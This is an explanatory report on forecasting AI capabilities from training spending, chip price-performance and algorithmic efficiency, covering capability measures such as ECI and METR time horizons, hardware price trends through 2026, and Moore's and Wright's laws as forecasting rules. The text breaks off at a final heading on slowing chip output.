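# Hardware cost, spending and algorithms as predictors of AI capabilities

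## The three drivers and how they combine

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often start from the inputs to an AI system. Developers produce a large AI model in a training run, during which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training runs have produced more capable models over time for three reasons: chips deliver more computing per dollar, developers spend more, and researchers find methods and data that make better use of the same amount of computing. Analysts chart each trend separately, and a forecaster can extend any one or all three into the future.

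Forecasters ultimately want to know what AI systems will be able to do at a later date, such as whether they will carry out a month-long software project by 2030, and none of the curves measures this. Direct records of ability are hard to extrapolate, as David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explained in a 2025 interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. A benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) usually starts out too hard for the models of its day. Developers then improve their models until scores approach the maximum, and the benchmark stops registering progress. Measures of spending and computation don't have this problem, because dollars and arithmetic operations have no maximum.

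It is useful to track the three drivers separately because their growth rates could change at different times. Investors might refuse to fund ever larger runs while chips kept improving, or research might slow while funding continued. A forecaster who extrapolates only the total cannot estimate how either event would affect it.

### Pretraining, post-training and inference

Developers build a modern language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a short word or a fragment of one) in an enormous body of text and code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this as training a compressor. The description rests on a result from information theory: the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store that text.

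Post-training covers everything after that, above all reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that was graded well. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Inference is the use of the finished model. Reasoning models use more computing per question because they write out long intermediate working before they answer.

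Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in pre-training and post-training. How a developer divides that total between the two stages can matter a good deal. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its earlier GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was the stronger model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, explains that post-training took up only a small portion of training compute at the time, and scaling it up brought very large returns.

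### From dollars to effective compute

The first step of the accounting is simple:

training compute = spending × price-performance

Spending here means the cost of the training run, and price-performance means the number of operations a dollar buys. If a developer spends $100 million and each dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, the run uses 10²⁶ FLOP. The equation is exact only if price-performance counts the operations the developer actually gets. Chips that sit idle during a run therefore lower price-performance.

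The second step brings in better methods:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the compute that a base year's methods needed to reach a given level of capability, divided by the compute that today's methods need. If the base-year methods needed 10²⁴ FLOP and today's need 10²³, efficiency has risen tenfold. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods then has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount the base-year methods would need to match it.

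The term "algorithmic" is slightly misleading because the ratio normally includes better training data as well as better model designs. Data may even contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, far below the scale of a frontier model, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain.

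Putting the two steps together gives the full identity:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

### Growth rates and their units

Effective compute is the product of spending, price-performance and efficiency, so if these grow by factors of *s*, *p* and *a* each year, effective compute grows by *s* × *p* × *a*. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, log *s* + log *p* + log *a*, so we can calculate each driver's share of the growth.

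Writers on the subject express growth in three ways, and a reader has to be able to move between them. For a quantity that grows by a factor *g* each year:

- the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*;
- the growth in orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) per year is log₁₀ *g*;
- going the other way, *g* is 10 raised to the OOM per year, or 2 raised to 12 divided by the doubling time in months.

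The doubling formula comes from solving *gᵗ* = 2, which gives *t* = ln 2 / ln *g* years. The 12 converts years to months.

Suppose, with round numbers chosen for the arithmetic, that spending doubles each year, price-performance grows 1.5 times and efficiency triples.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | OOM per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2× | 12.0 months | 0.30 | 32% |
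| Price-performance | 1.5× | 20.5 months | 0.18 | 18% |
| Training compute (spending × price-performance) | 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 50% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 50% |
| Effective compute | 9× | 3.8 months | 0.95 | 100% |

Adding the percentage increases (100%, 50% and 200%) would give growth of 4.5 times a year, half the true figure. Doubling times can't be added either, but orders of magnitude (OOMs) can, which is why forecasters tend to use them.

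The toy case also shows why it helps to separate the three drivers. If spending on a training run doubles every year, it rises from $100 million to $3.2 billion in five years. If developers then hold spending flat while hardware and algorithms keep improving at the same rates, effective compute grows 4.5 times a year instead of 9, and its doubling time lengthens from 3.8 months to 5.5. Progress slows by about a third in logarithmic terms.

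Measured rates fit the first step of the identity reasonably well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, reports that the cost of frontier training runs grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Multiplying these gives a factor of 5.2 a year, close to the measured growth in training compute of 5 times a year. The match is partly luck, because the compute series begins in 2020 while the chip series begins in 2023 and covers spending on AI chips in general.

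Small differences between estimates of efficiency growth become large when compounded over several years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three such estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency grows by a factor of 4 a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of 3. These correspond to halving times of 8, 6 and about 7½ months, which the essay treats as almost exactly the same conclusion. That is fair for describing the recent past, but over five years an 8-month halving time compounds to a gain of about 180 times and a 6-month one to about 1,000, so choosing between them changes the forecast nearly sixfold.

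### Three yardsticks of capability

To test whether any of these inputs predicts ability, a forecaster needs a measure of ability that spans many years and models. Three such measures are in common use.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges the results of dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, θ, and the benchmark's difficulty, *d*:

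score = σ(*k* × (θ − *d*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and *k* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With *k* = 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit above it scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. A fitting procedure finds the values that best reproduce the whole table of results, including results from models that have no tests in common. Epoch AI then rescales the capability values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. In Epoch AI's table of frontier models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 scores 153, with an uncertainty range of 151 to 155. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released a month later, scores 155, with a range of 153 to 157. These ranges overlap, so the gap between two neighbouring releases is much less informative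 than a trend over several years.

The weakness of ECI is that its points have no meaning outside the index. The zero is arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than a score of 130, and no score corresponds to being able to do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two models at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

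The time horizon is measured in a more concrete unit, human working time. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable timing. It runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve for the probability of success against the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Rein's examples range from picking out which of several files probably contains a password, which takes seconds, to repairing a neural network with scrambled components, which takes an engineer about eight hours. An example between these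 is writing a 20- or 30-line script to process a data file.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; agents usually finish them much faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on any one task can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

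Time horizon estimates are imprecise, and more so as models improve. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The interval was this wide because the test suite had too few long tasks. METR regards any figure above 16 hours as unreliable with its current suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure". Estimates of the growth rate are more reliable than estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounting for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons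 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any post-training. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and the loss on the whole text is the average over its tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so researchers also call it log-perplexity. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

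However, loss does not reflect post-training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Loss can even rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137, on Anthropic's internal scale, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models and estimated that ECI rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal loss, about half the pace of the best open models overall.

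### What the identity leaves open

The identity holds by definition, so no observation could contradict it, and nothing about how AI progress works follows from it.

It does not show that the drivers are independent. Higher spending may pay for experiments that uncover better algorithms, and some methods may help large training runs more than small ones. If so, a forecaster cannot vary one driver while holding the other two fixed, and the flat-spending calculation above would be too optimistic.

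The identity also does not show that capability follows effective compute. Analysts can count dollars and operations without looking at what a model does, but they infer algorithmic efficiency from capability. When a new model matches an old score with less training compute, they count the difference as efficiency, whatever its cause. Some of the difference may come from inference compute, which the identity leaves out. Within a few months from late 2024, developers scaled up inference, used more reinforcement learning and taught models to produce long reasoning. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated at about that time, but the changes came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

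Whether and when progress accelerated also depends on the measure. ECI at the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, and found that loss began falling about seven times faster in February 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, despite almost three years of rapid progress between them. Epoch AI found no acceleration on another measure, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. One possible reason is that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement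 learning at work under such tight constraints.

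## How fast AI chips get cheaper per unit of computing

Writers use the name Moore's law for three different trends. Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore originally observed that the number of transistors (microscopic switches) that fit on a chip of a given size doubled about every two years. Others use the name for growth in the speed of chips or in the amount of computing a dollar buys. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, calls this last trend "price-performance Moore's Law". Of the three measures, only computing per dollar appears in the identity for training compute.

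Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that, across 47 chips used in machine learning, speed doubled every 2.3 years and the number of transistors per chip doubled every 2.9 years. The speed trend leaves out a further gain of roughly ten times from adding tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply matrices (the main operation in AI) using less precise numbers.

Computing per dollar has grown more slowly than chip speed because prices have risen. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues examined 102 graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, released for data centres between 2007 and 2025 in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). Speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew 62% a year, but launch prices grew 15% a year, so computing per dollar grew only 41% a year. A forecaster who used the speed trend to predict computing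 per dollar would expect an 11-fold gain over five years instead of a 5.5-fold one.

### How analysts measure price-performance

The simplest measure divides a chip's speed by its price. Nvidia's H100, the main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs up to 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and sold for about $30,000 in 2023, so each dollar bought up to 33 billion operations per second. Calculating the total number of operations a dollar buys requires an assumption about how long the chip will be used. Over two years, the period Epoch AI assumed in its 2023 study, an H100 running constantly at full speed would perform about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar of purchase price.

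How fast chips get cheaper per unit of computing depends heavily on the number format, which sets how many bits a chip uses to store each number, usually 32, 16, 8 or 4. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise, but the arithmetic needs less circuitry and memory, and halving the bits usually doubles the speed. The H100 performs 1,980 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, twice its 16-bit speed. If a developer trains on H100s with 16-bit numbers one year and 8-bit numbers the next, operations per dollar double even though neither the chip nor its price has changed.

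The same effect can distort a comparison between two chips. Suppose a new chip offers twice as many 16-bit operations per dollar as a chip from two years earlier, a gain of 41% a year. An analyst who measures the old chip at 16 bits and the new one at 8 bits will find a fourfold gain, or 100% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues make this criticism of "Huang's law", Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's rule of thumb that GPU performance rises 25-fold every five years. Some versions of the law compare 16-bit speeds with later 4-bit speeds, which gives nearly double the growth rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found.

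One remedy is to multiply the number of operations by the number of bits. For the H100, 990 × 16 and 1,980 × 8 both give 15,840, so a change of format makes no difference. But if 8-bit training produces an equally good model, it saves the developer money, and the adjusted measure leaves that saving out. Developers can't repeat the saving many times, because few bits remain to remove below four. On some chips, the format still affects the adjusted score. Nvidia's B300 is about 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its score is 56% higher at 4 bits.

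Specification sheets give peak speeds, but real workloads run slower. Epoch AI cites a range of 20% to 70% of peak for AI training. If this fraction stayed constant, it would lower price-performance without affecting its growth rate. The fraction can change, however, because a chip's arithmetic circuits sit idle while it waits for data from memory or other chips. Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, memory capacity per dollar grew 9% a year and memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves in and out) per dollar grew 8%. A task limited by memory therefore gains much less from new chips than the 41% figure suggests.

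For inference, by contrast, peak speed has recently understated improvement. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied the index to chip sales and found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so dividing one by the other cancels that growth and leaves the improvement that peak speed did not capture, about 1.8-fold.

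Analysts also have to choose which price to use. A purchase price usually covers only the chip, while a rental price also covers the server, network, building, electricity and owner's profit, and moves with supply and demand. Adjusting for inflation matters less, but it raises the measured growth in computing per dollar because an old chip's price is higher in today's money.

### The series since 2023

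The growth of 49% a year on Epoch AI's dashboard, equivalent to a doubling every 1.7 years, comes from an analysis published in August 2026. Older studies mostly compared chip models, however few or many of each were sold. Epoch AI instead estimated what buyers as a whole received for their money in each quarter:

performance per dollar = Σ (speed × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

The calculation covers 24 chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others. Performance is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits, and price is an estimate of what buyers paid when the chip began shipping in volume. Epoch AI converted all spending to constant 2025 dollars. Without that adjustment, the growth rate would be 45%.

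Price-performance grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In the second quarter of 2024, the H100 and the similar H200 made up about 70% of spending. By the last quarter of 2025, their share was 1%, and two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, made up 79%. Per dollar, the GB200 delivers 1.76 times as much computing as an H100 at its 2025 price, and the GB300 2.33 times as much.

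Part of the flat stretch results from how Epoch AI records prices. It gives most chips a single price for their whole sales life, so the series misses any later discounts or price rises. But for the H100 and H200, it uses a price that falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

The average also depends on who makes the chips. Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much computing per dollar as an H100, but Epoch AI's price for the TPU is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while its price for an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large profit margin. If spending moved from Nvidia's chips to Google's, the average would rise even if no chip improved. Such a shift may be under way, because Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power of the TPUs shipped by Google's partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

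### Fitting a trend to a staircase

The 49% figure comes from fitting a constant growth rate to 12 quarters of data. When the data form a step, the fitted rate depends on how much of the flat and steep parts the window includes. Fitting different stretches of Epoch AI's quarterly figures in the same way shows how much the choice of window changes the rate.

| Period | Method | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
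| 2023 and 2024 | Fitted trend | 19% |
| 2024 and 2025 | Fitted trend | 83% |
| 2023 to 2025 | Fitted trend | 49% |
| 2023 to 2025 | First quarter compared with last | 40% |

The fitted rate for the whole period is higher than the growth rate between its first and last quarters. The data are flat at first and then rise steeply, so the fitted straight line starts well below the first observation and rises more over the period than the data do.

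A fitted trend is also slow to reflect a stop in growth. If price-performance stayed at its late-2025 level throughout 2026, a new fit to all four years would still give growth of about 41% a year. Price-performance rose by only about 2% in the final quarter of 2025, a possible sign of a new flat stretch.

Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval, 36% to 66% a year, does not fully account for how much the size of the step varies from one chip generation to the next, because the data contain only one complete change of generation. For a forecast of a year or so, the date the next generation ships in volume matters more than the average rate.

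Over longer periods the steps should average out. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 from 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, a 37-fold improvement in performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is also 49% a year. The agreement is encouraging, but the P100 had no tensor cores, so the comparison includes a large one-time gain from adding them.

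### Why earlier estimates were slower

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) of Epoch AI collected prices and speeds for 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. They found that 32-bit operations per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which is growth of 33% a year. Among the 26 models that researchers commonly used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but they suspected that part of this faster growth came from laboratories choosing better GPUs over time. They considered a doubling time below two years implausible. In Epoch AI's 2023 study, which also used 32-bit arithmetic, the doubling time for machine-learning chips was 2.1 years.

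| Study | Chips | Arithmetic | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 470 GPU models, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 machine-learning chips, 2010–2023 | 32-bit | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
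| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Adjusted for bits | 49% | 1.7 years |

Number format explains much of the difference. When Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the same chips at 16 and 32 bits, the growth rate was ten percentage points higher at 16 bits. Since 2016, designers have devoted more of each chip to low-precision arithmetic, which a 32-bit measure largely leaves out. Ranking chips by 32-bit performance can therefore give the wrong order for low-precision work. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that an AMD gaming card, the Radeon RX 7900 XTX, offered the most 32-bit operations per dollar, but that Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as many operations per dollar as the AMD card in 4-bit arithmetic.

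Inflation accounts for some of the rest. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust prices for inflation, so their 41% is best compared with Epoch AI's unadjusted 45%. The remaining four percentage points, left for the difference in period and weighting by sales, are well within the uncertainty of a three-year fit. The evidence for a real acceleration in hardware progress is therefore weak. A forecast for five or more years ahead could reasonably use 40% to 50% a year for low-precision computing, in constant dollars.

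The number format also explains much of the disagreement in even older work. A 2019 analysis by Bergal, cited by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, put the doubling time at 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 3 years for 16-bit, and 1.8 years for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication and an addition. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found little difference between formats, with a doubling time of 2.3 years at 16 bits, but they had 16-bit figures for only 91 GPUs, and their 95% interval ran from 1.7 to 3.6 years.

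### Memory costs and rental prices in 2026

All of these series end in 2025 or earlier, and prices rose in 2026. Memory was the main supply-side cause. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The logic dies, which do the arithmetic, made up only about 13%, so cheaper logic transistors can do little to lower the cost of the whole chip.

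Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, estimates that four chip designers spent $32 billion on HBM in 2025. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year, according to Epoch AI's sales series, so HBM spending equaled roughly a sixth of that. If HBM prices doubled and designers passed on only the extra cost, chips would cost about 16% more. That would cancel four to five months of progress in computing per dollar at 49% a year.

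Actual increases may have been larger. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that first-quarter 2026 contract prices for two common types of conventional memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised AI server prices by considerably more than their own costs had risen, and some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned projects. Somala notes that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of a planned $190 billion in capital spending, or about 13%, to higher component prices.

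Rental prices also rose, mainly because demand grew faster than supply. According to SemiAnalysis, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The chip's speed had not changed, so a dollar bought 28% less computing than it had five months earlier. Most observers had expected prices to fall, since Blackwell chips were arriving in large numbers and could do the same work more cheaply. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

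The size of the increase depends on which rental price an analyst uses. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put actual transactions in mid-October at $2.74 an hour, compared with a median of $3.53 in a sample of advertised rates. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon's cloud service charged $5.97 for prepaid blocks of time, up from $5.19 in August, and $6.88 for use on demand. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median posted price for the newest generation rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the price of the oldest chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The newest generation has gained more powerful models since 2024, so the rise in its median overstates the increase for any one chip.

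Whether buyers get more computing per dollar depends on when they pay and whether they buy or rent. Companies that bought Blackwell chips in 2025 got about twice as much peak computing per dollar as an H100 offered. Customers who rent H100s in late 2026 get less computing per dollar than they did a year earlier. It is still unclear whether chips bought in 2026 offer further gains, because Epoch AI's dashboard figure of 49%, though updated in November, is based on sales up to the end of 2025.

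A shortage raises the price of computing without making chips worse, and it can end when manufacturers add capacity. A forecaster estimating how much computing a fixed budget will buy in 2027 should start from current contract prices, which already reflect the shortage. For 2031, the long-run hardware trend is the better guide if the shortage has ended. Otherwise, the forecast needs a correction, because losing one year of progress would lower the five-year gain by about a third. An error of ten percentage points in the annual growth rate would have a similar effect.

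## Moore's law and Wright's law as forecasting rules

Computing per dollar from AI chips grew 49% a year between 2023 and 2025. Forecasters can project future costs with Moore's law, which assumes that costs keep falling as time passes, or with Wright's law, which assumes that they fall only as fast as manufacturers gain experience by making more chips. Forecasters also apply both laws to other products, from solar panels to beer.

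Under Moore's law in this general form, cost falls by a constant percentage each year, however much manufacturers produce:

cost = c₀ × e^(−*mt*)

Here *c*₀ is the initial cost, *t* is the time in years and *m* is the rate of decline. The cost of a unit of computing is the inverse of price-performance, so price-performance growth of 1.49 times a year gives *m* = ln 1.49, or about 0.40, and cost falls by 33% a year.

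Wright's law replaces time with cumulative production, *Q*, the number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

cost = c₀ × *Q*^(−*b*)

In this formula, c₀ is the cost of the first unit. The engineer Theodore Wright described the pattern in aircraft manufacturing in 1936. Each doubling of cumulative production lowers cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−*b*), which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines as the learning rate. If *b* is 0.32, cost falls by 20% when cumulative production rises from 1,000 units to 2,000, and by another 20% when it rises from 2,000 to 4,000.

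A forecaster who uses Moore's law needs only a date. Wright's law also requires a forecast of production.

### Why past data rarely separate the two rules

The economist Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 that the two rules become identical when production grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production grows at a constant rate *g*, so that *Q* = e^(*gt*) if we count it relative to its starting level. Then *t* = ln *Q* / *g*, and substituting this into Moore's law gives:

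cost = c₀ × e^(−*m* ln *Q* / *g*) = c₀ × *Q*^(−*m*/*g*)

This is Wright's law with *b* = *m*/*g*. Any data that fit one rule fit the other equally well, so no statistical test can distinguish them.

The condition is easy to meet, because cumulative production soon grows at the same rate as production itself. If a factory makes 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units in successive years, its running total is 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31, which also comes close to doubling each year. Irregular production makes little difference, because adding up past output smooths out its fluctuations, as Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) showed in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* By their formula, if output grows about 35% a year on average, the growth of cumulative production fluctuates only about 39% as much as the growth of output.

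They also measured *m*, *g* and *b* separately for 51 products. Five of them show how well Sahal's identity holds:

| Product | *m* | *g* | *m*/*g* | *b*, measured directly | Cost fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 38% |
| Hard disks | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 47% |
| Solar modules | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |
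| Laser diodes | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 17% |

The match is poorest for laser diodes, whose production was by far the most erratic of the five.

### How the rules performed in forecasting tests

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the rules by hindcasting. They fitted each rule to the data up to a given year, then checked its forecasts of later costs against the actual costs. Their database covered 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. Besides Moore's law and Wright's law, they tested Wright's law with a one-year lag, a rule based on annual output (economies of scale) and two combinations of these rules.

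Wright's law produced the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The two differed mainly at long horizons, where errors grew slightly faster under Moore's law, though this difference was only borderline statistically significant. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules.

Nagy and colleagues tested a rule that combined time and cumulative production, but dropped it from the comparison because it forecast badly despite fitting past data well. Sahal's identity would lead us to expect this result. When time and production rise together, a regression can attribute the fall in cost to them in many different proportions that fit past data equally well but give very different forecasts.

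The near-tie is weak evidence that the rules are interchangeable. They can be told apart only when production departs from exponential growth, and Nagy and colleagues pointed out that their database had too few such cases. They suspected that Moore's law would do worse over longer periods, because information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long spans.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how far wrong a forecast based on Moore's law is likely to be. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

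ln cost (this year) = ln cost (last year) − *m* + random shock

In a random walk model, shocks are permanent, so a shortage raises the whole future path of costs. A forecaster who fits a trend line instead assumes that costs will return to it. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons. This is a reason to start a forecast from the latest price, including the higher prices of 2026.

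If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock and the forecaster estimates *m* from *n* yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error after τ years is:

*K*² × (τ + τ²/*n*)

The τ term comes from new shocks, which accumulate over the forecast period. The τ²/*n* term comes from error in the estimated growth rate, *m*. That error compounds every year, so this term becomes the larger of the two once the forecast horizon is longer than the record used to estimate *m*.

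Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each made from six years of data and extending up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast horizon as expected, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts. This is probably because a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another such year. Once they allowed for this correlation, the model matched the errors at all horizons.

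For a technology as volatile as transistors (*K* = 0.24), a forecast based on ten yearly changes has a typical error (one standard deviation) of a factor of 1.3 after one year, 2.4 after five and 4.2 after ten, using Farmer and Lafond's correction for correlated shocks. If AI chips behave this way and the central forecast is a 7.3-fold gain in computing per dollar over five years, the actual gain has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 3-fold and 17-fold. Extrapolating Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate, 36% to 66% a year, gives a much narrower range of 4.7-fold to 12.6-fold, because that interval covers uncertainty about the past trend but not future shocks.

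Even these error estimates may understate how far off extrapolation can be. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no significant improvement over the full record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out. AI chips have a long record of improvement, so this selection matters less for them than for a new product.

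Lafond and colleagues later put Wright's law into the same random-walk form and compared it with Moore's law again. Wright's law performed only slightly better, even though they gave it the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. They judged Moore's law simpler and almost as accurate for forecasts that assume production continues on trend.

Some evidence favors Wright's law. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alberth that found it vastly superior when forecasting ahead by doublings of production instead of by years. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a test on six energy technologies in which models based on both laws, like expert forecasts, tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

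### Whether production causes costs to fall

If production growth changes, the choice of rule depends on whether production causes costs to fall. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain why ordinary data cannot show this. Lower prices attract more buyers, so falling costs can raise production as well as the reverse. Costs also fall for reasons unrelated to experience making the product, such as discoveries in other industries. An analyst can add a time trend to account for this outside progress, but it is then again hard to separate the effect of time from that of cumulative production.

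American military production in the Second World War helps separate the effect of cumulative production on costs from the effect of time. Battlefield needs drove demand, so low prices were not the main cause of high output, and production surged and then fell instead of growing exponentially. Lafond and colleagues collected 152 monthly records of labour productivity in making ships, aircraft and vehicles, along with changes in unit cost for more than 500 products. Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed per vehicle continued to fall as the cumulative total rose.

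Across the data, experience and the time trend each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs. This is good evidence that production lowers costs, but also that Wright's law on its own overstates the effect of production. The effect varied widely between products. The data were also insufficient to determine whether it came from workers learning by doing or from companies with more production also doing more research.

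Lafond and colleagues also review studies that complicate the relationship between production and cost. Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's Seattle bomber plant stopped growing when production slowed, which suggests that the gains came from the scale of current output rather than accumulated experience. Thompson attributed most of the productivity gains in building Liberty cargo ships to additional equipment. Funk and Magee found that technologies can improve a great deal before anyone sells them. Irwin and Klenow found that computer memory companies learned from foreign competitors' production, so a Wright's law forecast for chips should probably count the whole industry's output.

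### What happens if chip output slows

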